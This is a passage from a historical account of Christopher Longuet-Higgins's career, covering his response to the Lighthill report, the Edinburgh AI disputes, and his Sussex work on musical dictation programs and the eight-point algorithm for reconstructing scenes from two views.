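Longuet-Higgins argued that programs forced psychologists to be more precise about their theories, which they could then test directly. He even said that getting rid of inadequate theories was no longer the main problem, because running a program exposed its defects at once. That claim is too strong, because a run can show that a theory is incomplete or gives wrong answers, but not that people reach the right answers in the same way. He and Steedman, for instance, had checked their music programs against Bach's notation but not against listeners'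 judgements.

He next asked which sciences AI would enrich, and answered that it would be all those directly relevant to human thought and perception. He put these "cognitive sciences" under four headings:

- mathematical, including logic and the theory of programs
- linguistic, from the meanings of sentences to the sounds of speech
- psychological, including the study of vision, hearing and touch
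- physiological, covering the senses and the organs of the brain

Longuet-Higgins then coined the term "cognitive science", suggesting that the singular might be better because none of these subjects could ultimately be studied in isolation. According to the University of Edinburgh obituary, he had been unsure what to call his kind of research. Lighthill wanted to return such work to psychology and neurobiology, while the new name also covered mathematics and linguistics.

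Longuet-Higgins said that hardware and software were his only point of disagreement with Lighthill, but he then raised another. Although he held "no particular brief for bridging activities", he sympathised with Sutherland's defence of basic AI. He thought some problems recurred across the cognitive sciences. Proving a theorem, following a conversation at a noisy party and reading an aunt's handwriting all seemed to require the ability to bring together a wide range of knowledge in a flash, and he thought AI should study that ability in general.

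He may also have had a practical reason to take Sutherland's side. Lighthill's category C could include work on memory and language, but Sutherland defined it more strictly, requiring researchers to take account of the nervous system and reproduce the mistakes and limitations of real people or animals. Sutherland wrote that by this standard all the work at Edinburgh belonged in A or B. If Sutherland was right, a funding body that stopped funding category B might also have stopped funding the Theoretical Psychology Unit.

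Longuet-Higgins ended the commentary by warning that advanced automation might develop without regard to cognitive science. He feared that the spin-off would then "inflict multiple injuries on human society", but did not say what those injuries would be.

Bushell puts Longuet-Higgins "firmly on Lighthill's side", and the text supports this on technology, robots and the main purpose of AI. But Bushell also says that Longuet-Higgins saw AI only as a tool for understanding the brain, not as worthwhile research in its own right. That is hard to reconcile with the passage on basic AI. It is also hard to reconcile with the argument about software, because Longuet-Higgins wanted theories of the mind that could be developed before there was a theory of the brain.

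Longuet-Higgins's commentary can also be read as a defence of AI, but only of the kind that his own unit did. He praised the vitality of AI's work on language and vision and expected more from it. He did not ask for a computer or say anything in favour of the Edinburgh robot, and he attacked the official document that recommended more support for machine intelligence, so Michie had little reason to consider him an ally.

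### Michie's replies in 1973 and 1990

Michie used the same policy review as evidence for his own side. In his commentary he called it "home-spun" compared with Lighthill's imaginative survey, but he meant this as praise, because computer professionals had written it. He also complained that Lighthill had not consulted the leading Americans. Lighthill had listed five of them in his acknowledgements but had only read their work.

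Michie objected mainly to the label on category B. He argued that a robot is test equipment, like a wind tunnel. Nobody would call building wind tunnels the bridge between aircraft engineering and the study of bird flight, because the bridge is aerodynamics, the theory that applies to both. AI needed an equivalent, which he called intelligence theory and admitted was still primitive. In *Nature* that February he had called the term "artificial intelligence" not entirely happy, since the theory should cover natural intelligence too. His argument answers Lighthill better than a list of robots would have, but it depends on general principles that researchers had mostly not yet found. Michie could offer some theorems about search and a number of programming techniques. He also wanted the SRC to judge AI researchers by their contribution to computer programming, a test that would have suited his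 department much better than Longuet-Higgins's.

The argument soon became public, and in June 1973 the BBC filmed a debate at the Royal Institution in which Lighthill faced Michie, Gregory and the American computer scientist John McCarthy. Agar also cites a protest to Flowers from Nils Nilsson, of the Stanford Research Institute, and ten other researchers in the United States.

Seventeen years later Michie called the outcome a "shotgun divorce" between cognitive science and the engineering side of AI. By then Lighthill had told an interviewer that he had meant to dampen enthusiasm for cooperation between biologists and computer scientists. Michie thought this was nonsense, because AI was the area where the study of computing and the study of thought overlapped. He pointed to the psychologists who had worked on Freddy and said Longuet-Higgins's unit had laid "foundations of the highest quality"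 for cognitive science at Edinburgh and Sussex. The SRC had ended the robot project in February 1973, two months before it published Lighthill's survey. Many trained researchers went abroad when the money ran out.

Longuet-Higgins remembered the divorce selectively. In 1973 he had proposed that the SRC's Engineering Board pay for the automation side of AI and its Science Board for the psychological side, arguing that computer scientists who knew no psychology and psychologists who knew no computer science were both making important contributions. Sutherland had suggested a single panel for all formal research on cognition, and Michie opposed taking AI away from the engineers. Separate budgets would not have stopped the two sides from working together, but his position was odd for someone who later said that each needed the other's knowledge.

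Michie also changed his account of Lighthill's visit to Edinburgh. In 1973 he implied that Lighthill had not asked to see the robot. In 1990 he wrote that Lighthill had asked, but did not want the project's leaders to operate it or explain it to him.

In 1990 Michie argued that Lighthill had tried to cure a healthy field, asking, "Where was the sickness?" He may have been right about the research, but Howe's account of the school's senior staff suggests that the institution had problems.

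### The Feather committee and the resignation

The University Court, Edinburgh's governing body, set up its own review of AI under Norman Feather. His committee consulted people inside and outside the university and reported in 1974. It recommended keeping AI research but reorganising it. The university scrapped the school and created a single Department of Artificial Intelligence, headed by Meltzer. Michie received a separate Machine Intelligence Research Unit. The new department agreed to teach undergraduates and began its first course in 1974–75. This at least partly met the complaint Fleck describes from departments with heavy teaching loads.

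Howe writes that Longuet-Higgins "opted to leave Edinburgh for Sussex University". His papers include the 1974 letter in which he told Edinburgh that he intended to resign and move. Bushell reproduces the letter without citing any reason from it, but infers that the commentary damaged Longuet-Higgins's relationship with Michie and "probably hastened" the move. The order of events makes this plausible, but the two men had been at odds for years before the commentary appeared, and the university had already considered separating them.

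Lighthill was more definite, and in a 1982 letter to John Kingman, then chairman of the SRC's successor, he blamed the difficulties at Edinburgh for the departures of both Gregory and Longuet-Higgins. According to Agar, he also claimed in the letter that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish while Michie "moved to the sidelines", and that Michael Swann, the former Principal, agreed. Lighthill had a reputation to protect, and the worse Edinburgh had been before 1973, the better his report looked. His explanation for the departures still fits Howe's account of disharmony from the beginning, but it leaves out the attraction for Gregory of having his own laboratory at Bristol.

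Longuet-Higgins took his research professorship with him to Sussex. The Royal Society's catalogue lists him from 1974 in the Department of Experimental Psychology there, where Sutherland was professor.

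## Vision and music research at Sussex, 1974–1988

By 1974 Sussex had two separate groups studying the mind, though it had not taken up the brain institute that Longuet-Higgins and Gregory proposed in the 1960s. Longuet-Higgins joined the Centre for Research on Perception and Cognition, in the Laboratory of Experimental Psychology, along with Hinton and other members of his Edinburgh group. Stuart Sutherland, who had defended basic AI against Lighthill, was building up experimental psychology there. Land, a biologist who arrived in 1971, writes in his memoir *Sensory Systems at Sussex* that Sutherland had given up research "in favour of writing rather good book reviews", but had recruited one group to study vision and another, around Chris Darwin, to study hearing. Researchers nearby studied the eyes of owls, fish and shrimps.

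The other group was the Cognitive Studies Programme, which began in the School of Social Sciences in 1974. Its founders included Max Clowes, who had brought AI to Sussex in about 1969, and the philosophers Aaron Sloman and Margaret Boden. In a tribute to Clowes, Sloman (2001) describes the programme as an attempt to bring together psychology, linguistics, philosophy and AI. This was close to what Longuet-Higgins had called cognitive science in 1973, but he neither founded nor ran the programme. Its members put much of their effort into teaching. They developed POP11, a version of Edinburgh's POP-2, so that arts students with no mathematics could write programs that played games or analysed sentences. Clowes hoped the students would come to "experience themselves as computation".

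Longuet-Higgins had a research professorship and a small group at Sussex, and he seems to have run nothing larger for his first ten years there. From 1984 to 1986 he directed the Institute of Cognitive and Information Sciences. According to the University of Edinburgh obituary, the institute was meant to connect Sussex's scattered groups in computer engineering, computer science, linguistics and experimental psychology.

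### A program that takes musical dictation

The Bach programs that Longuet-Higgins and Steedman wrote at Edinburgh needed note lengths in exact ratios, which no human player produces. In October 1976 *Nature* published Longuet-Higgins's *Perception of Melodies*, which describes a program that could follow a live performance of a melody on an organ console and transcribe it.

Music students do the same task in an aural test. Their answer shows how the notes are related, but it is not an exact record of the sound, since every performance is a little out of time. Longuet-Higgins proposed that a listener builds a mental structure of rhythmic groups and musical intervals, remembers that structure instead of the sound, and uses it to recognise the tune later or sing it.

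Steedman (1977) explains in *The perception of musical rhythm and metre* that the program needed the player to begin by sounding a bar's worth of beats on a low note. The program took the beat as its unit of time and divided it whenever a note began partway through. Hardt (1991) writes in *Computational Accounts of Music Understanding* that it divided the unit into two if the new note came about halfway through, and into three if the note came about a third of the way through. It could then divide the smaller units in the same way.

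If the beats are 600 milliseconds apart, a note 310 milliseconds after a beat is close to the halfway point, so the program splits the beat in two. To keep its place in an expressive performance, the program accepts small differences in timing. If the next beat arrives after 630 milliseconds, it accepts the difference as long as it is within a fixed tolerance, and it can also use the delay as evidence that the player is slowing down.

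Choosing the names of the notes was a separate problem, as it had been for the Bach programs. Longuet-Higgins gave each note name a number, its "sharpness", by counting steps of a fifth from C. G is 1, D is 2, A is 3 and E is 4, while F is −1 and B flat is −2. G sharp is 8 and A flat is −4, although they are the same organ key. Once the program had a keynote, it used only the twelve names from five steps below it to six steps above. For a keynote of C, the range is −5 to 6, which includes A flat but not G sharp, while for A it is −2 to 9, which includes G sharp but not A flat.

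To find the keynote, the program assumed that the melody began on either the first or the fifth note of the scale, and used the second note to choose between them. In a 1979 lecture Longuet-Higgins added rules for changes of key. He called an interval chromatic if its two notes were more than six steps apart in sharpness. If a note made chromatic intervals with both its neighbours, the program renamed it and changed the key to fit. For example, suppose a melody in C contains a B, then the black key between G and A, then an E. Calling the black key A flat puts it nine steps from B and eight from E. Calling it G sharp reduces the distances to three and four, and the notes spell a chord of E major. Hardt points out that Longuet-Higgins did not give a precise method for choosing the new key.

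Longuet-Higgins tried the program on the cor anglais solo from the third act of Wagner's *Tristan und Isolde*. The solo is a much harder test than a fugue subject because it is long and unaccompanied, mixes duple and triple rhythms, and often leaves the key.

Hardt notes that the program's rule for the opening key works for most of Bach's fugue subjects but fails for "I Dream of Jeannie with the Light Brown Hair", which starts on neither of the two expected notes. The program also needed a bar of beats beforehand, which a human listener doesn't. Steedman treated finding the beat as a separate problem and looked for repeated melodic patterns. In 1982 Longuet-Higgins and Christopher Lee published their own rules for it. Their program measured the time between the first two notes and predicted that another would come after the same interval. If one did, the program doubled its unit and predicted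 again. A longer note arriving early could stretch the unit. Hardt admired the simplicity of these rules but found that the program settled on an answer too quickly and had little means of undoing it. It always grouped a run of equal notes in pairs, so it would get the opening triplets of a fugue wrong.

None of this shows that people hear melodies the way the program processed them, but *Structure and expressive timing in music performance* (Desain, 1991) suggests a way to test whether they do. A program that tracks tempo will lose the beat if the player slows down too abruptly. If people track tempo in the same way, there should be a limit to how sharply a performer can slow at the end of a piece before listeners lose the rhythm, and that limit should depend on the rhythm being played. Desain thought this might explain the shape of a musician's final slowing better than the popular comparison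 with a moving body coming to rest. He cited some evidence that fitted but did not consider the question settled.

Converting performances into scores remained difficult for decades. *L'age d'or de TATA* (2022), a set of workshop slides that reproduces the opening page of the 1976 paper, calls it "a holy grail" of computer music since the 1970s. Late in his career Longuet-Higgins worked on the reverse problem, turning a score into a performance with convincing phrasing. He never published that work, which survives only in his notebooks.

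### What the moving eye can learn

Longuet-Higgins and Clowes both worked on vision, but on different problems. Clowes treated a picture as something like a sentence, with lines and regions as its syntax and solid objects as its meaning. Longuet-Higgins studied motion and changes of viewpoint. Sloman notes that natural vision mostly involves these, and that as far as he could tell they never interested Clowes.

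In 1980 Longuet-Higgins and K. Prazdny published a paper on what an observer can work out from the moving image on the retina. If someone looking at a post with a tree behind it turns their head, the images of both shift together, but if they step sideways, the nearer post shifts more than the tree. Only translation, the movement of the eye from place to place, produces image motion that depends on distance.

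The equations make this explicit. Suppose the image of a point is at horizontal position *u* and vertical position *v*, and the point is at depth *Z*. The eye moves sideways at speed *U* and forwards at speed *W*, and turns about its three axes at rates *A*, *B* and *C*. The horizontal speed of the image is then

(*uW* − *U*)/*Z* + *Auv* − *B*(1 + *u*²) + *Cv*

Depth appears only in the first term, and the equation for vertical speed has the same form. At the edge of a post, where near and far points lie in almost the same direction, the turning terms are almost equal, so subtracting one point's image motion from the other's cancels them. The difference lies along a line through the place in the image towards which the eye is heading, and two or more such lines from different parts of the image cross there. The observer can therefore find the direction of travel while turning, and then the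 relative distances of things in the scene.

### Two views and eight points

The 1980 analysis dealt with continuous motion. In *A computer algorithm for reconstructing a scene from two projections*, Longuet-Higgins (1981) analysed two separate views, from two eyes or from one moving eye at different times. The algorithm uses the images to compute how the two viewpoints are related, without being given this in advance. He argued that this matters for human vision because the retinal images are much more accurate than any other information people have about where their eyes are pointing.

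He assumed that the points in one view had already been matched to those in the other. This matching is called the correspondence problem, and it is itself hard. The version below also requires a known focal length.

Write a point's position in the first view as *x* = (*u*, *v*, 1) and in the second as *x*′ = (*u*′, *v*′, 1). Here *u* is the point's sideways distance divided by its depth, and *v* is its height divided by its depth. If a point is at *P* in the first camera's coordinates, it is at *RP* + *t* in the second's, where *R* is a rotation and *t* is a shift. The two cameras and the point form a triangle, so the two lines of sight and the line between the cameras all lie in one plane. In algebra, this condition is

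*x*′ᵀ*Ex* = 0, where *E* = [*t*]×*R*

*E* is the essential matrix, [*t*]× is the three-by-three matrix that takes the cross product of *t* with any vector, and the raised T turns a column of numbers into a row. Surveyors already used the condition, and E. H. Thompson, whom Longuet-Higgins cited, had published on the problem in 1959. Longuet-Higgins's method avoided the difficult equations by first solving for *E* and then working out the camera's movement.

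In a simple example, a camera moves one unit to the right without turning. A point starts at (2, 1, 4), which is two units to the camera's right, one unit up and four units away. Dividing by the depth puts it at (0.5, 0.25) in the first view. After the move, the point is one unit to the camera's right, so it appears at (0.25, 0.25). The condition reduces to *v*′ = *v*, so a sideways move cannot change a point's height in the image. The horizontal shift is the distance the camera moved divided by the depth. Here the shift is 0.25, so the depth is 1/0.25 = 4.

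In general the algorithm does not know how the camera moved, so it starts with nine unknown entries in *E*. Multiplying out the condition for one matched point gives one linear equation in those entries. For the point above it is

0.125*e*₁₁ + 0.0625*e*₁₂ + 0.25*e*₁₃ + 0.125*e*₂₁ + 0.0625*e*₂₂ + 0.25*e*₂₃ + 0.5*e*₃₁ + 0.25*e*₃₂ + *e*₃₃ = 0

Every such equation has zero on the right, so multiplying all nine entries by the same number leaves it true. The equations can therefore determine only the eight independent ratios between the entries. Eight independent equations, from eight matched points, are enough to do this, which is why people call the method the eight-point algorithm.

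Five points are enough in principle, because a rotation has three unknowns and a direction has two. But the equations for five points are nonlinear and can have several solutions. Longuet-Higgins used eight points, which gave him linear equations that could be solved by standard methods.

The next steps recover the camera's movement and then the scene. Tomasi, in *The Eight-Point Algorithm*, sets them out in a modern form, with the matrices in the opposite order:

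1. Find the direction of *t*, which is the only direction that satisfies *t*ᵀ*E* = 0. Its sign is still unknown.
2. Find the rotations that fit *E* and *t*. There are two, so with the two signs of *t* there are four possible arrangements of the cameras.
3. For each arrangement, work out where the lines of sight to each point meet. Only one arrangement puts the points in front of both cameras, and the depths in that arrangement are the answer.

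These depths are relative. If the camera in the example had moved two units and the point had been at (4, 2, 8), the point would still have appeared at (0.5, 0.25) and then at (0.25, 0.25). A model village photographed from two nearby places can produce the same images as a real village photographed from places further apart. The scale can't be determined from the two images alone, but an observer can work it out from the distance between the viewpoints or the size of one object.

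The method fails for some arrangements of points, even with perfect measurements. If all the points are on a flat wall, the equations are not independent, and many different matrices satisfy them. The method also fails for the eight corners of a cube, wherever the cameras are. Longuet-Higgins wrote a short piece on such cases, "Configurations that Defeat the Eight-Point Algorithm", which Faugeras cites in *In Memory of Hugh Christopher Longuet-Higgins*. Longuet-Higgins was still working on ambiguous pairs of images in 1988.

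Noise was a greater problem in practice. In the example, an error of 0.01 in the shift of 0.25 changes the estimated depth from 4 to between about 3.8 and 4.2. For a point 40 units away, the shift is only 0.025, and the same error gives an estimate between about 29 and 67. Errors also affect *E* itself, and many researchers concluded that the algorithm was too unstable to use.

Richard Hartley showed in *In Defense of the Eight-Point Algorithm* (1997) that much of the trouble came from the choice of coordinates. He was working with a related matrix for cameras whose focal length is unknown, and people usually measured image positions in pixels. A point 1,000 pixels across and 1,000 down gives an equation whose coefficients range from 1 to 1,000,000, so small errors can have a large effect on the solution. Hartley moved the origin in each image to the centre of the matched points, rescaled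 them so that their average distance from it was √2, solved the equations and converted the result back. With this change the simple algorithm performed about as well as the best iterative methods and ran much faster.

Programs now usually use far more than eight points and look for the matrix that best fits them. According to Tomasi, this matrix is typically the starting point for bundle adjustment, which refines the camera positions and the scene together until the predicted images match the measured ones as closely as possible. Many systems start from a five-point method instead, but the eight-point algorithm is still a standard part of the subject. Tomasi (2022) taught it to students at Duke University in *Epipolar Geometry and the Eight-Point Algorithm*.

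The Edinburgh obituary is generous in calling this work an important contribution to understanding how the brain analyses depth and distance. The 1981 paper proves that two images contain enough information to recover the scene, up to scale, once the points have been matched. That is useful to psychologists, but it doesn't show that the brain solves eight linear equations, as the algorithm does. The algorithm's clearest success has been in engineering, although Longuet-Higgins had justified AI on other grounds in 1973.

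### *Mental Processes* and the prize

Longuet-Higgins collected his papers on memory, language, music and vision in *Mental Processes: Studies in Cognitive Science* (1987), the first volume in a series from the MIT Press and the British Psychological Society. In *The Master Program of the Human Mind*, a review for *The Scientist*, Matheus counted 31 papers, all but one already published. He thought them diverse and original for their time but would have preferred a new book. Putting them in one volume made a case for the name "cognitive science", which Longuet-Higgins had invented, since a net of switches, a talking noughts-and-crosses program and a theory of melody would otherwise have belonged to different subjects.

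Longuet-Higgins retired in 1988. That August he reviewed a book on the mind for the *London Review of Books*. His review, *Mental Processes* (Longuet-Higgins, 1988), had the same title as his own collection and began with the computer's influence on "our ways of thought". Twenty years earlier, he wrote, people who prided themselves on their innumeracy had found the computer something of a joke. Now it seemed to threaten the economy, the nuclear balance and even human dignity. He asked whether an "Ultra-Intelligent Machine" was about to displace humanity, or whether the fear came from "an inflamed imagination" that realism and clear thought could cure. The term "Ultra-Intelligent Machine" went back to I. J. Good, who had worked with Michie at Bletchley Park. The wording suggests that Longuet-Higgins leaned towards the second view, but in 1973 he had warned that automation developed without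 cognitive science could injure society.

Computer-vision researchers named a prize after him, and its winners go back to 2005. According to the IEEE Computer Society's *Longuet-Higgins Prize* page, it is awarded each year to papers from CVPR, the field's main American conference, for significant impact in the ten years since publication. Some winning papers are close to his own work, such as Yasutaka Furukawa and Jean Ponce's method for building detailed three-dimensional models from many photographs, which won in 2017. Most address other problems, especially recognising objects.

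The IEEE Computer Society (2026) announced the latest winners after the conference in Denver that June. One was *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, by Kaiming He and three colleagues, who made it practical to train much deeper neural networks by adding connections that skip layers. The other was *You Only Look Once*, by Joseph Redmon and three colleagues, whose network finds and labels the objects in a picture in a single pass. Every winning paper since 2024 has been about neural networks, an approach that Longuet-Higgins spent years trying to persuade Hinton to give up.
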